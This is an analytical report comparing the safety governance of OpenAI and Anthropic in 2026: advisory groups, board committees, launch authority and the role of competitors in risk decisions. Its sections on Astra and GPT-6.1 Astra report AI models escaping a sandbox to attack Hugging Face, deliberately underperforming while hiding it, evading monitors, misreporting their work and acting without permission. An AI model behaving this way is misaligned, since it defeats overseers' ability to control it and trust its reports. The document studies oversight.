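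Finally, the group sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive or his delegate, who decides whether to proceed and can accept any remaining risk. If the group wants to hold Heron until staff have tested the filter in more languages, the chief executive can reject that advice and release Heron. The framework doesn't require him to give the group a written explanation. The board can reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

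OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks. This requirement discourages pointless delays, but it also means members have to justify a pause in a way they don't have to justify a release.

The group has the final say on some questions that come before its launch recommendation. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether doubtful cases fall under the framework. These decisions can matter as much as the launch recommendation, because staff don't have to write a Capabilities Report for a model outside the framework.

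Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is least complete for the most dangerous models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to abilities at the "Critical" threshold, the higher of its two. Under the framework, staff must halt further development until the company has worked out adequate standards. OpenAI needed these standards by September 2026, when it released Astra, its first model at the Critical level (*Safety overview*, 2026).

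### Disagreements and emergencies

The framework doesn't mention voting. If members disagree, the chair decides. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but not minority views, so the chief executive could get a confident recommendation from an evenly divided group. The company's September 2026 guidelines for training runs are better in this respect because they require a colleague to write a dissent report.

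If the group and the chief executive disagree, the chief executive decides. He can also act before the group has reported, because OpenAI specifies that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by prolonging its review. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a committee that could stall a launch indefinitely would in effect have a veto, and it would be less clear who was responsible for the outcome. A deadline would have solved that problem, but OpenAI went further and allowed leadership to make decisions "without the SAG's participation".

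If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can use the framework's fast track to ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no time limit for this and doesn't require staff to pause work in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, included a hypothetical example. Staff discover a better way of prompting a model, forecast that the next model will reach critical hacking ability within six months, and ask for a fast-track review. The group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, and development of the new model stops until safeguards are ready. The board lets the decision stand. Everyone also agrees in the document's other example, so neither shows what would happen if the chief executive rejected a warning.

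A similar situation arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI credited internal evaluations and expert assessments but didn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The group may well have taken part, since a short statement would not necessarily list everyone involved, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone used the fast track.

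Less than two weeks later, OpenAI described a much faster way to stop dangerous activity in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. They therefore have more direct power to stop a training run or test than the Safety Advisory Group does, although the procedure doesn't cover decisions about release.

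### What OpenAI changed after 2023

The group had the same basic relationship with leadership in the 2023 framework, which also let leadership make decisions without the group's participation. That framework differed mostly in who else had a role and how much they were told.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints |
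| Regular evidence | Monthly report from the Preparedness team to the group, leadership and the board | Capabilities Report for each covered model, and a Safeguards Report where the risk calls for one |
| Board's information | Appropriate documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports if it requires them |
| Staff's information | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits for sensitive information |
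| Requesting the fast track | The Preparedness team | "We", with no team named |
| Standard for release | Remaining risk of "medium" or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |
| Emergency drills | The group calls for them, ideally at least once a year | OpenAI gives them lower priority and favours continuous adversarial testing |

Some of the changes are improvements. Under the 2023 rules, staff checked safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works. That should give the group a better idea of whether a determined attacker could get past Heron's filter.

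Dropping the monthly report is harder to defend. The report came whether or not a launch was approaching, and it included forecasts and a search for new kinds of risk. Under version 2, the group receives most of its evidence because someone wants to deploy a model, which is when a warning is most likely to delay a product.

The change also affects employees. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. The right to request a summary would help somewhat, but only if employees know there is something to ask about.

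### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance, so the Safety Advisory Group has no more power over launches than before.

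The group's advice now feeds into a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions they might stop being acceptable. The justification covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework does, including harmful manipulation, loss of control, and a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the group has to review all these additional risks. The justification draws on recommendations from the group and outside experts "as available and appropriate", and it is unclear whether that qualification applies to the group or only to the experts.

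OpenAI's legal department runs the update process for this framework, though the Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose changes. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership.

### The reported break-up of the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team originally supplied most of the group's regular evidence by running the dangerous-capability tests, forecasting new risks and writing the monthly report. According to Obsolete, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to another job in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025. A spokesperson said several teams were by then sharing the preparedness work. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team.

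The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro moved to the implications of AI that can improve itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

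OpenAI disputes the main claim in the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether those people still form a team.

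The company's stated reason was "streamlining", as reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". The Next Web offers a better argument for the change. People can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers learn about problems sooner and can help fix them.

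The article objects that no single team now has a complete view. Jain's position partly addresses this, since she can ask all three leaders for their findings. But having the same manager doesn't guarantee that they will produce a joint assessment, and OpenAI has not said who writes one.

### What this does to the group's evidence

Splitting the work by subject should do the least damage when a risk falls within one subject. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI's evaluations detected Astra's hacking ability, and the warning still led the company to slow its work on the model.

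Risks that cross subjects are more of a problem. OpenAI's framework describes a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods. Such a model might get around the company's sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, making every other risk harder to track. A cyber specialist might report the hacking ability accurately while a biology specialist relied on tests in a sandbox that the model could escape. If nobody combines their findings earlier, the Safety Advisory Group has to do it, and its members presumably have other jobs.

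The Hugging Face attack also shows that having a dedicated team does not guarantee good evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. By all accounts, the Preparedness team still existed at the time.

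Under Version 2, that model might not have gone to the group anyway, because staff have to submit a Capabilities Report before deployment and the model was unreleased and still in testing. OpenAI can choose to review a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but a forecast that underestimates the risk wouldn't prompt a review.

OpenAI seems to recognise the gap. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching once-hypothetical critical thresholds. OpenAI plans to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The most useful change for the group would be a regular report during training that covers all the risks together, much as the monthly report once did.

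Such a report would still need an author with some independence. Jain manages the people who prepare the evidence, and under version 2 the head of the safety organisation also works with the group to oversee the framework. She is probably best placed to combine the findings, but her doing so makes the group's view of the risks depend heavily on one executive. The safety organisation became part of research in July, according to The Next Web.

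### The seven questions

| Question | Answer for the Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | The chief executive or a delegate appoints members for one year; the framework has no separate rule on removal |
| Who pays it, and what stake does it hold? | OpenAI employs the members; the framework sets no limits on their shareholdings |
| Who sets its scope? | The framework, which leadership can change; the group decides doubtful cases |
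| What can it see? | Both reports, other relevant material, and the results of any deep dive it requests |
| When does it report? | Before deployment, and sometimes during development |
| What can it stop? | Nothing on its own authority |
| What can it publish? | The framework gives it no right to publish; OpenAI controls public disclosure |

The group's greatest strength is access. It can ask for a new experiment in the middle of a review without negotiating a contract. Unlike an outsider who arrives a few weeks before launch, members can also influence models that don't exist yet, because OpenAI asks them to recommend investments in safeguards that future models will need.

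Members have much less recourse if leadership ignores them. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through an internal channel, but rejecting the group's advice isn't a breach. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. It could keep that promise for Heron without disclosing that its advisers had recommended against the release.

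## The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board

The Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors who oversee safety and security at OpenAI. OpenAI has given it the authority to delay a release, which the Safety Advisory Group lacks, and Sam Altman no longer sits on it. Formally, this makes it a much stronger check on Altman than the advisory group is. It is harder to tell how the committee uses its authority, because OpenAI's main public accounts of two major decisions in September 2026 don't mention the committee.

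### How Altman left the committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, with the first set due in 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: board chair Bret Taylor, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, former Sony Entertainment president Nicole Seligman, and Altman. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) listed five more members, all OpenAI executives, including Aleksander Mądry, who then ran the Preparedness team. Including Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI.

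OpenAI formed the committee just after news emerged that it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on safety. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had left that month and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Given that criticism, Fortune (2024) expected Altman's role on the committee to attract scrutiny. Including staff made some sense because they knew the models better than any outside director. But Altman would be helping to review his own launches, and executives who disagreed with him would have to contradict their boss in front of other directors.

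Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June 2024. In August, OpenAI (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining both the board and the committee. Kolter researches AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems, so the committee gained a technical expert who wasn't on OpenAI's staff.

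On 16 September 2024, after its Safety and Security Committee completed a 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Time reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts stepped down from the committee, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman remained on the full board.

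OpenAI said the new committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with (quoted in Newsio, 2024). The phrase "along with the full board" makes it unclear whether four committee members could delay a launch if the other directors, including Altman, wanted to go ahead.

As its one example of the committee's work, OpenAI said that members had reviewed the test results for o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning, and the criteria used to decide whether it was ready to launch. Reviewing the criteria is useful because a model can pass tests that are too easy. OpenAI released o1 the week before it announced the new committee, so at least some of this review probably took place while Altman was still a member.

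### What changed in the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised into two main bodies, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a business called OpenAI Group PBC. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The Foundation controls the Group and owns a significant share of it. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security practices in both bodies.

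The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plans for a year before the change. According to Fortune (2025), the main commitment they obtained was that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. He would still have "full observation rights" at every meeting of the Group's board, and access to the information it received about AI safety decisions.

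Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed that his committee would keep the authority it already had. The committee therefore mostly gained better access to information and a written record of OpenAI's promises in an agreement with a state official. That record still matters because OpenAI can revise its own blog post at any time, but would have to explain itself to Bonta if it excluded Kolter from a meeting.

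Kolter's right to information is limited, though, because it lets him see what the Group's board sees. If executives don't take a problem to that board, he would have to know enough to ask about it. The rule about putting safety first is also hard to enforce, because executives who want to launch a model are more likely to argue that its safeguards are good enough, which they may well believe, than that revenue matters more than safety.

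The committee is part of the Foundation's board and presumably draws its members from that board, as most board committees do. When the OpenAI Foundation announced its newest member in September 2026, it didn't say who had nominated him, how long he would serve or who could remove him, nor did it mention any role for regulators, employees or other outsiders in choosing him.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

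The new member was Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, however, he is a director of the Foundation and a member of the committee, but only a non-voting observer on the Group's board. As a Foundation director, he can still help overrule the Group board's decisions after they are made.

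Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. According to a footnote to the announcement, in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's recusal deals with the most obvious conflict, since he won't test models from OpenAI or its competitors for the government while overseeing OpenAI's models for the Foundation. But the government loses his help with evaluations, and he may already have learned about other companies' unreleased systems, which recusal can't change. A commentary on the Chinese news portal ifeng described discussion of a possible conflict of interest and left open whether the appointment was a real commitment to safety or public relations. It should carry limited weight, since it wrongly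 identified Christiano as the centre's head and didn't mention the recusal.

The French technology site Begeek was also sceptical. Its article *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, and not a reassuring one, given how much criticism OpenAI's safety procedures were facing. The timing does look convenient for OpenAI, but that doesn't mean Christiano will be a compliant director, and his own account of why he joined is unflattering to the company.

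In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a precise model. He is concerned that AI may soon automate AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next, while developers still train their agents to maximize reward. Such training could lead an agent to undermine human control and hide what it has done.

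He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing its safety practices. He believed people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The most practical effect of Christiano's appointment may be that the committee can question staff better. Kolter is no longer its only expert in machine learning, and a second person who understands alignment tests can notice when a reassuring result depends on how the test was built. But Christiano arrived too late to do this for Astra. The Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September, six days after the launch.

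### Who cleared Astra

OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's own staff produced the strongest evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how company experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser, then stepped in only for safety and to check results. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain greater privileges.

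Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those two results to argue for a lower classification, but it chose the higher one, which meant more work and a later launch. On this question, its staff don't appear to have picked the commercially convenient answer.

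Staff then wrote an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI says it informed the "Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Either Altman or his delegate cleared the model, but OpenAI didn't specify which.

The committee's part in the launch decision is unknown. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient and did not name any person or body. Its launch-day safety overview was no more specific. The committee may have questioned staff for hours and insisted on changes, or it may have received a short briefing after management had decided. Given the committee's role under the framework, its members probably at least knew about the launch, but no public evidence shows that they approved it.

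The launch did come with conditions:

- Ordinary users got a version that refuses much of the riskier security work. A small group of testers could use the advanced abilities first, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI applied a stricter setting that refuses a wider range of requests.
- Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools, and can pause or end a task. They don't cover every way of connecting to Astra, and in some cases can send an alert but not stop the task.
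- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. Wider internal use as coding agents came only after a period of restricted deployment.

OpenAI also paused certain frontier training runs for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept a large run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when Astra launched. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee asked for any of these pauses.

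Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". This staged release gave OpenAI a brief chance to catch problems, but probably didn't give a committee of part-time directors enough time to study what the first customers found.

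### What the committee could have questioned

The directors had plenty to discuss. Many of OpenAI's results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted forbidden systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Four outside companies tried to get past the safeguards and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

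But the monitors had become less dependable. OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also affects the rest of the evidence, because a test of dangerous abilities is informative only if the model is trying.

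OpenAI could reasonably point out that Astra hid its failures because testers told it to, and that other tests suggested it was less inclined to break rules than its predecessor. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack in the test based on Hugging Face. A director could accept this and still want to know more about what Astra does when nobody has told it to hide anything.

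The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitors would work on Astra overall. A committee with the authority to delay a release could have asked OpenAI to wait for those tests. Waiting might not have been worth it, since OpenAI was already adding monitors and restricting access. But the committee exists to examine such decisions, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone brought this one to its members.

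Six days after the launch, OpenAI edited the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that not observing failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting. Anyone judging the original results would have wanted this information, and the committee is one of the few bodies that could have asked for it before the launch.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

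Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns about the new model during internal testing, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had aimed to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead.

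The company confirmed the decision the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from The New York Times.

Staff found the problem and an executive explained the decision to the press, but these accounts don't establish who made it. Jain may have had the authority to cancel the model herself, or she may have recommended cancellation to Altman. The Safety Advisory Group or the committee could also have been involved. The committee's authority to stop the model isn't evidence that it did so.

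The decision may not have gone through the Preparedness Framework. Deception and overstepping permission are not among the framework's capability thresholds, and a company can drop a disappointing product without any formal safety process. But OpenAI counts harmful actions by the model itself as one of the two main risks from a system with Critical hacking ability, and alignment is its first defence against them. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as Astra, which seems likely, a drop in alignment would have weakened a safeguard that the framework requires.

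The cancellation is still good evidence that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI. The decision was probably easier than it would have been for Astra, because the company already had a strong model on sale and expected to build better ones. Management was also willing to cancel. The committee matters most when researchers raise the same concerns but management wants to launch anyway, and neither case shows what would happen then.

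The committee could have had some influence without taking any formal action. Executives who expect hard questions from Kolter may drop a weak model before he asks them. This influence would leave no public trace, so an outsider can't distinguish a committee that has it from one that management ignores.

### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Answer for the Safety and Security Committee |
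|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | Presumably the Foundation's board; OpenAI has not explained how it chose the newest member or who could remove him |
| Who pays it, and what stake does it hold? | The members' pay and personal shareholdings are unclear; the Foundation they serve owns a significant share of the company |
| Who sets its scope? | OpenAI's board, within commitments made to two attorneys general; it covers safety and security across the Foundation and the Group |
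| What can it see? | The chair can attend every meeting of the Group's board and see the safety information that board receives; Christiano can observe as well |
| When does it report? | It has reviewed at least one model before launch; its timing for Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra is unknown |
| What can it stop? | It can delay a release, though OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether it needs the full board's agreement |
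| What can it publish? | It has no known duty to publish; OpenAI and the Foundation have spoken for it |

The committee's main strength is its power to stop the company from acting, and its main weakness is how little the public can learn about its work. Members of the Safety Advisory Group know more about each model, but they can only advise. Staff evidently see the committee as a place to take complaints, since Korbak, Wang and Balesni made it the first addressee of their letter about their dismissal.

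### Whether the directors are independent of the company

OpenAI calls the committee independent, and its members are more independent than the staff on the Safety Advisory Group. Altman can't give them a poor performance review or move them to another project. They answer to a nonprofit with a charitable purpose. Two of them, Kolter and Christiano, have no vote on the business's board, which makes it easier for them to focus on the Foundation's interests.

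The separation is weaker for the other three members. Fortune reported in November 2025 that they also sat on the OpenAI board, and Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the Group's. Directors who serve on both boards help approve the company's plans and then review the risks of carrying them out. They may still be willing to object, but if delaying a launch would embarrass the Group, it would embarrass them too.

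The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed. Suppose a nonprofit owns a quarter of Heron's developer, which is worth $400 billion. If a three-month delay reduced that value by 2 percent, the nonprofit would lose $2 billion on paper. Even directors who owned no shares themselves could sincerely regard that money as future grants for medical research and conclude that a delay would do more harm than good. A rule that puts safety before finance helps, but the directors still have to judge how large the risk is, and the money could influence that judgement.

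OpenAI's history gives directors a further reason for caution. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, and six months later he became one of the committee's first members. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but the episode showed that legal control is difficult to use when employees and investors side with management.

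The committee is fairly independent of Altman but much less independent of OpenAI's commercial success. This degree of independence may be enough when managers have overlooked a danger, because the directors have little reason to cover up someone else's mistake. It is less reassuring when a launch is both risky and extremely valuable, since the Foundation would share in the gains.

OpenAI could make the committee's independence easier to judge with very little effort by stating in each system card whether the committee reviewed the launch, when it did so, and whether it asked for changes. This information would not help an attacker, and it would give outsiders some of the verifiable evidence that Christiano wants them to use.

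## Anthropic's executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust is a small group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to elect most of its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for accepting the risks relies heavily on the argument that its competitors would create them anyway.

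### How executives approve a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, each report describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It covers every model Anthropic has released to the public. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports, either because they might sabotage important work or because they could automate research.

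Suppose Heron's developer adopted these rules. Its specialists would assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues would look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company would usually also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and all the comments would then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company can deploy or develop. After approving the report, they would promptly send it to the board and the Trust with their decisions and the internal feedback.

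Passing on the feedback is a good rule. If a company biologist thought the tests of Heron's filter were too easy, directors and trustees could read that criticism even if it hadn't persuaded the executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, doesn't have to record minority views. But Anthropic's promise covers only internal feedback, so the two executives might not share an outside expert's objection with the directors and trustees.

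The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. Giving one person all these duties makes it clear who is accountable if something goes wrong, but it also lets the person who applies the rules settle most disputes about what they mean.

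Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints or removes the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Since both have to approve a Risk Report, either can probably hold it up. This gives the officer more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise, but the officer is an employee whom the chief executive can presumably replace.

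Risk Reports don't follow the release schedule. If Heron came out two months after the last report and was significantly more capable than earlier models, the company would publish a separate analysis of its risks. If a model used only by staff were much riskier, the company would have 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. The officer would still have to approve the relevant decisions. But the company's duty to send the decision and the feedback to the board and the Trust applies to Risk Reports, so neither would necessarily see all the material on Heron before the launch. For models deployed internally between reports, the company has to explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

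### When the case depends on competitors

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risks of its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0 (February 2026). It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

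This allows what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose attackers can get past Heron's filter, but a competitor already sells an equally capable model with a weaker filter. Heron's developer could admit that such models are dangerous and still argue that releasing Heron adds little to the danger. The argument may well be correct, but every company can make it, and each release justified this way could make the next one easier to justify.

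Anthropic has two rules to guard against misuse of this argument. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish extra analysis, subject to redactions. The analysis must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

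This second rule is stronger than OpenAI's because Anthropic's executives would have to persuade trustees who gain nothing from the launch. OpenAI's management can relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release without anyone else's approval.

But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive receive the report before the board or the Trust does. These two will therefore probably decide whether their own decision needs further approval. They could sincerely believe that Heron's safeguards are good enough and that the comparison with competitors is only a supporting point. Directors and trustees could disagree when they read the report, but Heron might already be on sale by then.

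Anthropic handled a similar problem better elsewhere in the policy. An external review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that can automate AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The company could likewise let any of them invoke the marginal-risk rule.

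The rule requires approval of the Risk Report, not of individual launches, and it is unclear whether a model released between reports would have to wait. The policy also does not require the chief executive to abstain when the board votes on a report he has already approved, so the Trust's approval is more independent than the board's.

Anthropic has also made some promises for situations in which competitors give it less reason to go ahead. If it is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors all have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them before going ahead. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies, and again it doesn't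 name anyone outside management to decide.

### Who sits on the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director before the company sold shares to the public. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

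The public offering in November changed how the three other directors get their seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, describes a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including who fills those three seats. A company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the share. Public investors can also vote, but they can't outvote the founders if the founders agree.

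Anthropic's board receives Risk Reports from the chief executive, who is also a director and whose sister chairs the board. The other directors can still ask difficult questions, but one who wants to reverse a launch has to argue against the people who run the company and lead the board's meetings.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters report. The Trust appointed both to the board, and neither works at Anthropic. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has two. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. Drug companies have to convince sceptical outsiders that a product is safe before they can sell it, so this experience may help him notice when the evidence for a filter is weak.

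It is less clear when the board would step in. For *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, head of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy normally leaves the decision to the two executives. But directors of an American company can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so a majority of the board could stop a launch.

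### Who the trustees are

Anthropic created the Trust to balance the interests of shareholders against those of the public. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and is designed to keep them from having any financial interest in the company.

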